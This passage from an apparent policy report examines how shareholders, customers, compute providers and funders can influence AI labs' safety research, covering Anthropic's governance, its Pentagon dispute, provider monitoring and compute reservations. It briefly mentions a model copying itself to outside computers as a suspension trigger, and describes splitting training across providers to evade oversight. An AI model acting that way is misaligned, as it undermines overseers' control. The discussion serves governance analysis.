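| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes between them |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
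| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |

The founders' 50.1% of the votes comes from a single share with no claim on profits. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together they own about a tenth of the company but hold more than half the votes. Investors' votes matter if most of the founders can't agree, because the special share's votes then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The special share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

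The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule them. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer who spoke to Stokel-Walker, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He had seen no explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model.

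No outside investor can force Anthropic to do less safety research by voting. Investors' interests may be more likely to affect its research through employees who own shares. An employee whose shares were worth $5 million at the end of Anthropic's first day of trading would have had about $2.8 million nine days later. The share price can influence employees without any investor contacting them, but it is not known whether it has changed anyone's research.

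The prospectus is firmer evidence, because it records what the company told investors. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. It also expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to sound as much as possible like a normal business. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had loosened one of its main safety commitments, arguing that a lab that kept such a promise alone would fall behind and barely reduce the overall risk.

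Competition could explain all this just as well as pressure from shareholders, since a lab owned entirely by its founders would still have rivals.

Some of Anthropic's former allies no longer give it the benefit of the doubt. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, accused the company of "gambling with our lives". On the day of the listing, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters, who wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human help. Former employees and others close to the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people.

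Anthropic answered Coxon by pointing to its tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and to its policy on when to slow down or strengthen its safeguards. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top", in which labs compete on safety and benefit from careful development. The reply and the criticism can both be right, since Anthropic could be more careful than its competitors and still be moving faster than is safe.

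### The Pentagon's deadline

Customers can also pressure a lab, and in 2026 one customer forced Anthropic's investors to decide how openly to support the company's limits. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration later renamed the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked for a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance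 AI would make possible. Anthropic couldn't see directly how the department used Claude, and had no technical means of enforcing either restriction.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a term meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on their customers. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

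The contract brought in at most about $100 million a year, or 0.5% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) put at about $19 billion. But business customers supplied about 80% of that revenue, and many of them also worked for the Pentagon. So did Anthropic's main suppliers of compute, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and on the broadest reading of the ban, Anthropic could have lost them.

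Anthropic's investors mostly kept quiet in public about its dispute with the Pentagon. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up at a meeting with Hegseth. One investor feared that speaking out would make things worse. Another said that Anthropic had asked for silence, so the lack of public support doesn't prove that investors had abandoned the company.

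Investors were more active in private. Reuters reported that Amodei talked to Jassy, that the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq were in touch with Anthropic's executives, and that some investors called their contacts in the administration. The investors mainly wanted to stop the government from barring every Pentagon contractor from using Claude. Some were annoyed that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". But investors also recognised that Amodei couldn't give in without alienating staff and customers who had chosen Anthropic because of its stand.

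The six investors whom Mathews interviewed disagreed about Anthropic's position. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap opposed it. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but warned that America's adversaries were developing the same capabilities with fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought that Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost the company money. The six were a small sample of about 270 investors, and none of the largest spoke on the record.

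Support became more public once the dispute reached the courts. A trade group that includes Amazon and Nvidia had already written to Hegseth to express concern, but its letter did not name Anthropic. Microsoft then asked the court to block the designation, the Associated Press (2026) reported. In April, a group of "values-led investors" filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Chambers' *Norton Law Files Amicus Brief in DC Circuit*.

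The government's supporters thought Anthropic had claimed a power no company should have. The America First Policy Institute held that private companies should not dictate the terms of war to the government (O'Neill, 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). Hegseth had made a similar point at the February meeting, adding that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on the day the deadline expired, although it said it had the same two red lines.

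The courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the Department of War was free to choose another supplier but had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government. In September a divided federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under a separate supply chain security law. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider in October, and the case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

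Anthropic kept both limits throughout the dispute. Investors reportedly pressed it to make peace, and one of them openly disagreed with its position, but no reporting shows that anyone made further investment depend on dropping the limits. Investors may have been more forceful in private, but if so, they didn't change Anthropic's decision. The limits concerned how a customer could use Claude, so we can't infer much from the dispute about whether investors could change Anthropic's research.

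### What an investor can ask for, and when

Before investing, a venture fund can examine a lab's approach to safety as carefully as its accounts. It can ask who has the power to delay a release, and talk to someone who has tried to delay one. It can ask former researchers why they left and whether their contracts allow them to answer. Few funds seem ready to do this well.

ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* describes a survey of 56 venture capital professionals. Nearly three-quarters believed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices would do better financially, but only 14%, or about eight people, rated their own firm's assessment of AI risks as good. Even if the 56 were a random sample of the profession, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 26%. Only 27% thought their firm had enough expertise. The article's author works for one of the organisations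 behind the research. That organisation offers training and a tool for these assessments, so it has an interest in finding that funds need help. "Responsible AI" covers much more than safety research, including privacy and transparency.

Amnesty International USA and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre had found similar gaps in 2023, when they looked at ten large venture firms and two start-up accelerators that were investing in generative AI. Only one of the twelve said it checked for human rights problems before it invested. Some of the others may have checked without announcing it.

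Pressure can also come from the pension funds and endowments whose money venture firms manage. About half of survey respondents expected responsible AI to come up the next time their firm raised money. A pension fund can require safety checks in the agreement that sets up a venture fund, and this also helps ease the managers' worries about their fiduciary duty.

At signing, the investor can ask for a covenant, a promise in the contract with a stated consequence for breaking it. Suppose a lab is raising $2 billion, and the lead investor, who negotiates the round's terms, is putting in $600 million. It pays half immediately and the other $300 million when an outside tester confirms that it has had four weeks to test the lab's next major model before release. The second payment depends on the tester getting access, not on a good result, so the tester is under less pressure to approve the model.

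Waiting four weeks might cost the lab $150 million in sales. If *r* is the chance that another investor would replace the missing money, breaking the promise costs the lab, on average:

(1 − *r*) × $300 million

That comes to $240 million when *r* is 20%, so the lab does better to wait, but only $60 million when *r* is 80%, so the lab does better to release the model early and find the money elsewhere. The two costs are equal when *r* is 50%. The lead investor can improve its position by persuading the others in the round to hold back money on the same condition. If they all did, the lab would lose far more by breaking the promise, and fewer investors would be left to replace them.

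A lead investor might still be tempted to waive the condition, since it owns part of a company that wants to launch. The contract should require someone without shares, such as the tester, to agree to any waiver.

Information rights are probably easier to get. If a cloud company can see a lab's revenue every week, a large investor can reasonably ask for a summary of safety tests every quarter and immediate notice of serious incidents. An investor that avoids learning of a danger so that it won't have to act gets little protection under the UN's standard for banks. Private investors' information rights usually end when a company lists its shares, so anyone who wants safety reports after a listing should get the lab to promise to publish them.

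Once a company is publicly listed, its shareholders can propose resolutions at the annual meeting, most of which are only advisory. In February 2024, 37.5% of the votes at Apple supported a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. A similar proposal at Netflix won 43.3% that June. At Meta, a proposal for a report on misinformation from generative AI won about 17% in May 2024, but Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes. These are large minorities for proposals that management opposed, but none of the proposals asked the company to spend more on safety research.

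Official vote totals at a company like Anthropic would understate support for a resolution among shareholders other than the founders. If the founders held half the votes and opposed a resolution that 40% of the other votes supported, the official total would show 20% support. This problem is becoming more common. In 2025, 41% of companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures in Lichtenberg.

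An investor that has failed to change a lab can sell its stake, but it then loses the chance to question the lab, and the buyer may not care about safety. An investor that sells should say why, because a lab that still needs money will have to explain the departure to the next investor. At Anthropic, a sale by a strategic partner could also create new votes, because Class N shares generally convert to Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. Someone who bought Amazon's stake could therefore vote on matters that Amazon cannot, though the founders would still have 50.1% of the votes.

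## What compute providers can see, require and refuse

Amazon has no voting rights at Anthropic, but Anthropic trains and runs much of Claude on Amazon's machines. A provider like Amazon could check who its customers are, monitor how much compute they use and cut off those who break the rules. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that providers should do all of this for customers who build the most advanced models, and that the law should require it.

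They compare compute providers to airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse to carry some of them, and to banks, which record payments and investigate suspicious ones. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips in one place, and only a few companies rent out that many. A government that enlists those companies can therefore reach most large developers without burdening a student who rents one GPU. This argument relies more on the providers' usefulness than on their guilt, which fits Gunnemyr's view that being able to put a problem right is a reason to do so, even for a company that did nothing to cause it.

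### Four roles

The first role, security, is the least controversial. Providers already guard their buildings, update their firmware and keep customers' systems apart. *Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that these measures are good enough against most opportunistic thieves if the customer is careful too, but almost certainly not against hackers working for a government. A lab should worry about those hackers most, because a stolen model comes without the controls its developer put around it.

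Record keeping is the easiest role because providers need most of the records for billing. After an accident, the records could show who rented the chips that ran a harmful model.

Verification takes more effort, because the provider has to compare what customers say with how they used the machines. Large training runs are recognisable because tens of thousands of chips stay almost equally busy for weeks, exchange data with one another in regular ways and have little contact with the internet. Running a finished model for the public produces constant internet traffic.

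Enforcement can mean closing an account, which any provider can do. It can also mean stopping one job, slowing it down or reducing the number of chips. To block one dangerous model and leave the customer's other work alone, a provider must be able to see which model is running.

| What the provider wants to know | What it can use without reading the customer's code or data | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
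| Who the customer is | Names, bank details, tax numbers, login locations | Customers can fake much of this or hide behind another company |
| How much compute it used | The types of chip and the hours on the bill | Hard to fake, but doesn't show how hard the chips worked |
| Whether it was training a model or running one | Power use, network traffic, how busy the chips were | Customers can disguise the pattern, probably at some cost in speed |
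| Which model, data or safety test it used | Almost nothing | The customer would have to supply proof |
| Whether the research was for safety or capability | Nothing beyond the customer's own description | The description may be wrong or dishonest |

Researchers have tested the third row in small experiments. Using technical data from more than 3,000 jobs, software learned to tell ten designs of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. But researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, so the software might do worse with real customers. Even 95% may be too low. Suppose 10 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs are training runs that it should report, and its software is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. The software would catch nine or ten of the runs and raise about 50 false alarms, so about five out of six alarms would be wrong. Training has also become harder to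 recognize since 2024, because labs now put much more compute into reinforcement learning. In this method, a model generates large numbers of answers and learns from them, and generating answers looks a lot like ordinary use.

The last row matters most for the research agenda. Suppose a lab rents 2,000 GPUs for ten days to retrain a model to admit its mistakes, and later rents them for another ten days to retrain it to write better software. The two bills would be identical, and the power use and network traffic could be nearly identical. Even reading the code might not show which run was which, since the same training program can serve both purposes.

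Confidential computing may eventually help with the fourth row. Some recent chips have a sealed area that can prove which program ran inside it without revealing anything else. A lab could use this to show its provider that it had run a particular safety test. That would help show that the lab had met a safety condition requiring the test, but it would not show how much of the lab's research is for safety. Finding that out takes an audit inside the lab.

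### From opening an account to refusing service

Know-your-customer rules, an idea from banking, require a provider to establish who a customer is and whether its use is permitted. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government impose such rules for large amounts of compute. At the time, American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting their most advanced chips.

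Suppose a start-up asks an American provider for 30,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia GPU, for six months. The provider first collects the company's legal name, tax number and bank details, and finds out who ultimately owns the company. If the ownership is unclear, the provider can commission an investigator's report, as banks do for risky clients. It also checks the names against government lists of banned customers. The start-up declares that it plans to train a large language model.

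The provider then has to watch for the point at which it must file a report. The best-known threshold is 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations, in one training run. It comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they have to convert:

- An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.
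- Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 34% of full speed, an H100 does about 336 trillion operations a second, or 1.21 × 10¹⁸ an hour.
- Reaching 10²⁶ operations therefore takes about 82.6 million chip-hours.
- The start-up's 30,000 chips supply 720,000 chip-hours a day, so it crosses the threshold on day 115.

The 34% comes from *Governing Through the Cloud*, which put the requirement at about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. That estimate looks too high, since 38,000 would be enough by the calculation above.

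The provider can't rely on the estimate of day 115, because the bill doesn't show how hard the chips worked. At full speed, they would reach the threshold after 39 days. If the start-up used 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast, they would reach it after 57 days at the same 34%. A careful provider would therefore ask the customer for its own count of operations by day 39. A high count might have an innocent explanation, since a company that used the same chips to run a finished model would also pass 10²⁶ operations without training anything.

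A dishonest customer could rent 10,000 chips from each of three providers and train the model in stages. Each provider would count only a third of the total by day 115. To catch this, providers would have to track how fast a customer uses compute as well as the running total, and share some information with one another.

If the start-up can't show that it has told the government about the run, the provider can refuse to supply more chips, pause the job, or close the account and report the customer. The provider should ask for proof before the run begins, because refusing then is much better than stopping the run later. At $2.50 an hour each, 30,000 idle chips cost $1.8 million a day, so a one-week pause over a misunderstanding would waste $12.6 million. The contract should say who pays for a mistaken pause.

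At the same price, 82.6 million chip-hours cost about $207 million. Few customers spend that much on one model, so there are few checks to make, but the threshold misses any danger from cheaper models.

### What the law requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. So a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in another country.

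Attempts to widen providers' duties failed. Biden's order told the government to make providers identify foreign customers and report those who trained very large models, and the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order a year later. A California bill, SB 1047, would have made operators of large computing clusters check customers who rented enough compute to train a very large model, and be able to shut down the computing those customers were using. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

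Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a narrower rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, and it counts data centres that work as a single network together. Data centres that were already serving these customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

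"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running at 34% of full speed, that many would need more than 12 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The export rule therefore covers far smaller customers than Biden's reporting threshold did, but only those from particular places.

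The purpose of the new rule is national security. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. The rule covers a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for interpretability research, but not an American company that trains a model on 100,000 of them without running any safety tests. A provider could therefore comply fully without learning anything about whether its customers' research is safe.

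Safety laws mostly put duties on developers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires the developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but doesn't require their compute providers to check that they do. So a trustee or shareholder who hears that a provider "knows its customers" should ask whether it checks anything besides their nationality.

Egan and Heim support oversight but opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access to American cloud services, because a provider can see how much compute a customer is renting and stop the service at any time. Nobody can do either with a chip that has been shipped abroad. They also warned that a ban could push Chinese companies towards their own suppliers. The 2026 rule requires a licence rather than imposing a ban, so its effect depends on how many licences BIS grants.

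### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and an earlier company review had found no evidence that the Israeli military was breaking them. This time Microsoft brought in an outside law firm, and on 25 September it announced that it had cut off some of the storage and AI services it supplied to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

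Microsoft said that it had not looked at the customer's data. Its reviewers used the company's own business records, which supported parts of the reporting, including details of the ministry's storage use in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft therefore enforced its terms using only the kinds of information in the upper rows of the table. But it acted only after journalists had told it what to look for, and high storage use alone would not have shown that the files were phone calls.

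The refusal was also narrow, as Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including those for cybersecurity. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the first report, well before the announcement, and planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. If so, the surveillance probably continued without Microsoft.

### SpaceX's right to take its chips back

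In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 GPUs. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic badly needed the chips because its revenue and usage had been growing 80-fold a year, when it had planned for tenfold. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that he agreed to the lease after spending time with Anthropic's senior staff to learn how they made sure Claude was good for humanity. He added that SpaceX could take the chips back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity".

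Providers rarely say publicly that they considered a lab's safety work before supplying it with compute. But Musk's condition about harm to humanity was not in the press release, and Euronews (2026) could not confirm that it was in the contract. Musk did not define such harm either. The programmer Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counted, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. SpaceX is an awkward judge of harm because it owns xAI, whose chatbot Grok competes with Claude. Euronews also reported that Grok generated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days in early 2026.

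SpaceX may not need a safety clause to take the chips back, because its contracts with Anthropic let either side leave on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. In May the deal was worth nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October the two companies had enlarged it to as much as $120.5 billion and postponed the first date for giving notice. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) calculates from the filings that the earliest exits are therefore now in early April and late May 2027.

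Musk has said that SpaceX asked for the short term because it "might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily rent the capacity to others, given the shortage, or use it for its own models. If that is still true in 2027, SpaceX would lose very little by leaving, even though Anthropic pays it $3.1 billion a month.

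The investor Chamath Palihapitiya pointed out that SpaceX could also use the exit clause to raise its price. If chips become scarcer, it could cancel and offer Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the current rate, the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reported. At the full rate, that would cost Anthropic an extra $3.1 billion to $6.2 billion a month. Musk replied that the clause also puts SpaceX at risk, because the company will earn less if compute becomes plentiful and cheap.

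Musk's public statements don't make the supply more secure. In July he promised never to cut off Anthropic's access, according to the Brazilian site iMasters' *Elon Musk aluga servidores para a rival Anthropic* (2026). In November, after reports that Anthropic might stop renting in 2027, he said SpaceX would be happy to take the compute back but he expected the opposite, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). So far SpaceX has only increased the supply.

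### When a refusal protects the public

Microsoft enforced a rule it had published before the dispute, and it relied on evidence examined by an outside law firm. It cut off only the services involved and explained why. It gained no compute that it needed for itself, though it had a reputation to protect and employees who had been protesting for months. If SpaceX ended Anthropic's contracts in 2027, it would not have to give a reason, and it could use the chips to train Grok. Even if Musk believed that Claude was dangerous, nobody outside the company could tell that decision apart from an attack on a rival.

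Unlike a rival, which may be too quick to refuse a lab service, a provider that owns part of the lab may be too slow. Amazon, for example, would reduce the value of its own stake in Anthropic if it suspended the company's service over a safety failure. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that linked companies also have a reason to collude on false reports, since both profit from rapid progress. It recommends extra outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme, and eventually perhaps limits on the partnerships.

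Contracts could deal with both problems. The provider and the lab could list the events that justify a suspension, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or the lab hiding a serious incident. An assessor whom both sides chose at the start would decide within, say, ten days whether one had happened. In an emergency, the provider could pause the affected job immediately, but not the whole account. To remove the temptation, the contract could bar the provider from using the freed chips for its own models for six months. If the provider had shares in the lab, the contract could also let the assessor order a suspension that the provider didn't want.

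These terms would not affect a provider's right to leave for ordinary business reasons. A lab can protect itself from such a departure only by negotiating a longer notice period or by using several suppliers, as Anthropic does.

### Objections to making providers supervise labs

Labs can object that supervision would expose their secrets, because even without reading code, a provider can see when a customer begins a big training run and roughly how large it is. One reply is that providers already collect this information and would pass it on only when they had good reason to suspect a violation. That answers the objection for a provider that only rents out machines, but Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX also make AI models. At these companies, the staff who check customers should work separately from those who build models, and auditors should test the separation.

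Governments may also want the information. In 2022 the US government used a surveillance law to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services when asked. A foreign lab may reasonably fear that a safety report will reach an intelligence agency. The best protection is for the provider to collect as little as possible, which limits what a government can obtain from it.

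A second objection is that companies shouldn't act as private police. Banks also police their customers, but legislators write the rules and a regulator checks that banks follow them. If a law requires some developers to have a licence to train a model, a provider that refuses an unlicensed customer isn't making policy. The objection is much stronger when a provider enforces its own ideas about good research. Providers can't distinguish safety research from capability research, so a provider that tried to favour one would have to rely on customers' descriptions of their work and its own executives' opinions.

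Customers might also move to a provider that asks fewer questions, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to do. Stored recordings are relatively easy to move, but the chip shortage that makes it easy for SpaceX to replace a customer also leaves a lab that needs 38,000 advanced chips for three months with few other providers. Smaller projects can move much more freely. Over time, strict rules in one country could drive business to others, so *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests international standards like those against money laundering. Countries could have to adopt them to get the best American chips. The paper acknowledges that this could hurt American chip companies and would work only while the United States and its allies make the best chips.

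The hardest objection to answer is that a lab can own its data centres. Google trains its models on its own machines, so no separate company is there to check the customer or refuse service. One proposal is to apply the same duties to compute a company supplies to itself. But a company that reports on itself is hardly an independent check, and it won't refuse itself service, so the government has to supervise it directly. Biden's order made companies report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at full speed, whether they rented it out or not. Officials learned where the biggest clusters were, but not what ran on them. As more labs build their own data centres, supervision through providers will cover less of the most important research.

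### Compute given to safety research

Providers can also give compute to safety researchers who couldn't otherwise afford it. Since a typical academic AI researcher can use only about four GPUs, even modest gifts could make new experiments possible.

| Source | Amount | Who can use it | Only for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit | A cluster that opened with 256 A100 GPUs | Researchers with approved projects on AI safety, free of charge | Yes |
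| Amazon Web Services, through the Alignment Project | Up to £5 million in cloud credits | Researchers who win the fund's grants | Yes |
| OpenAI's researcher access programme | Up to $1,000 per project in credits for using its models | Researchers who apply with a proposal | No, but safety is a priority |
| Microsoft and Nvidia, through the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot | $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft, $30 million in computing and software from Nvidia | US researchers and educators who apply with a proposal | No |
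| Amazon's Build on Trainium | $110 million | University researchers who use Amazon's own Trainium chips | No |
| Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer | 5,448 GPUs | Researchers in Britain who apply through public calls | No |

Little compute is reserved for safety research. The Center for AI Safety has 256 GPUs, which could give 64 researchers four each and supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year. By June 2026, Anthropic had agreed to rent 325,000 GPUs from SpaceX, most of them faster, which would supply as many GPU-hours in seven hours.

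None of the laws described above requires providers to do more than this, so whether they owe more is an ethical question. Young's reasoning supports a duty to help, because providers have power over AI research and profit greatly from it. But a duty to help is usually weaker than a duty not to contribute to harm, and it doesn't specify an amount. The best reason for a provider to pay for research that labs and governments also neglect is that it can help more cheaply than almost anyone else. If Amazon gave away 0.1% of AWS's annual sales in credits, they would be worth $184 million at list prices, more than Coefficient Giving gave in technical safety grants in 2025.

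Credits can cost a provider much less than their list price when chips would otherwise stand idle. When chips are scarce, each free hour is one the provider could have sold. A provider could reduce the cost by giving researchers spare capacity that it can take back at short notice. This suits experiments that can save their progress and restart, but not tests that must run without interruption.

Compute can also be shared more efficiently. The US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a Northeastern University project that runs large open models on shared machines and lets researchers study the models' internal computations remotely. Many people can experiment on the same copy of a model, so none of them needs enough GPUs to run it alone. Credits for using a company's finished model are less helpful for interpretability, because they usually let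 researchers see its answers but not the computations behind them.

The rules for access to compute matter almost as much as the amount provided. If a provider sells its own models, an independent panel should choose which projects get its compute, and the provider shouldn't see the results before publication, because some of the most useful research may embarrass it. Since the provider can't tell safety research from capability research by watching the machines, the panel also has to read the proposals and, a year or so later, what the researchers published. Researchers need a guarantee that they won't lose compute over an unwelcome finding.

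Research teams need more than compute. Four researchers who get 64 GPUs each may need an engineer to keep a large experiment running, and cloud credits can't be used to pay salaries. Many credits also expire, so a team that spends six months hiring an engineer may lose much of its credit. A provider could delay the start of the expiry period until the team is ready, or a philanthropy could pay for the engineer while the provider supplies the chips.

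## Reserving a share of a lab's compute for safety

Labs have far more compute than providers give to safety researchers, so a funder that wants more safety research could ask a lab to reserve some of its compute for that work.

### What became of OpenAI's 20%

In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its existing compute to safety research over four years, the best-known promise of this kind. The company's main hope for the research was a new team called Superalignment, according to its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).

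Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to the 20%. They said the team got its compute through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. One of them said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. If OpenAI had 100,000 GPUs in July 2023, the first reading would have given the team 20,000 of them for four years, and the second only 5,000. On the third, OpenAI could have met every deadline up to the point when it disbanded the team, after ten months.

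Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. But Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work. The team of about 25 then had nobody senior enough to win disputes over compute.

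A share of compute isn't really reserved if managers can renegotiate it every quarter. OpenAI's pledge had no schedule or agreed method of calculation, and no outsider had the right to check it. It was also vague about who would use the compute, since OpenAI expected many teams to contribute to the work.

### A third of the budget or a quarter of the chips

In 2024, Bengio and colleagues proposed reserving at least a third of AI research budgets for safety. If a lab uses 50 units of compute for capability research and 5 for safety research, a third of the total would be about 18 units. But a budget also covers salaries, so a lab could meet much of the target by hiring safety researchers and still use most of its chips for capability research.

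Labs rarely disclose how much of their compute goes to safety, but Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that safety took about 6% of the company's research compute in one week of 2026. If that share is typical, reserving a third for safety would increase it more than fivefold. The evidence is thin because it covers a single week and Anthropic classified the compute itself, though the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

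By August 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading labs had signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of "pacing" AI, or deliberately slowing its development. In response, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggested among other proposals that labs use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, so safety would get at least five-sixths of all research compute. The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it once the rules worked.

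A milder proposal, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), would require labs to reserve 25% of their compute for safety once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The 25% figure comes from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of capital costs, but there is no obvious reason why an AI lab should need the same share as a reactor.

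### Who could require a share

| Body | Instrument | What it could do if the lab fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation that controls a lab, such as the OpenAI Foundation | A board policy or a clause in the lab's charter | Replace the directors |
| Investor | A covenant tied to a later payment | Hold back the payment |
| Lender | A covenant in the loan agreement | Charge more interest, stop lending or demand early repayment |
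| Compute provider | A condition in the service contract | Withdraw a discount or refuse to add capacity |
| Government agency that buys AI | A condition in the purchase contract | End the contract |
| Regulator | A law or licence | Fine the lab or stop its training runs |

Most of these bodies have less leverage than they appear to in the table. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate 5% of its compute would be worth about $2 billion a year. Suppose a lender with $42 billion outstanding, the most that Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic, charged an extra quarter of a percentage point whenever the lab missed a 5% safety share. The penalty would be $105 million a year, and a lab that wanted the chips for capability research would pay it. To match the value of the compute, the lender would have to charge nearly five extra percentage points.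 A better approach would be to make each new instalment of the loan depend on the lab meeting the share.

A purchase contract is weaker still. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most about $100 million a year.

A compute provider can't tell safety research from capability research by watching its machines, so it would need an auditor's certificate, as would the lender. A regulator would also need an auditor, but only a regulator could bind every lab at once. The AI Futures Project assumed the US government would enforce its proposals, though it thought a state government or an agreement among labs might be enough for some.

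### How a lab would prove its share

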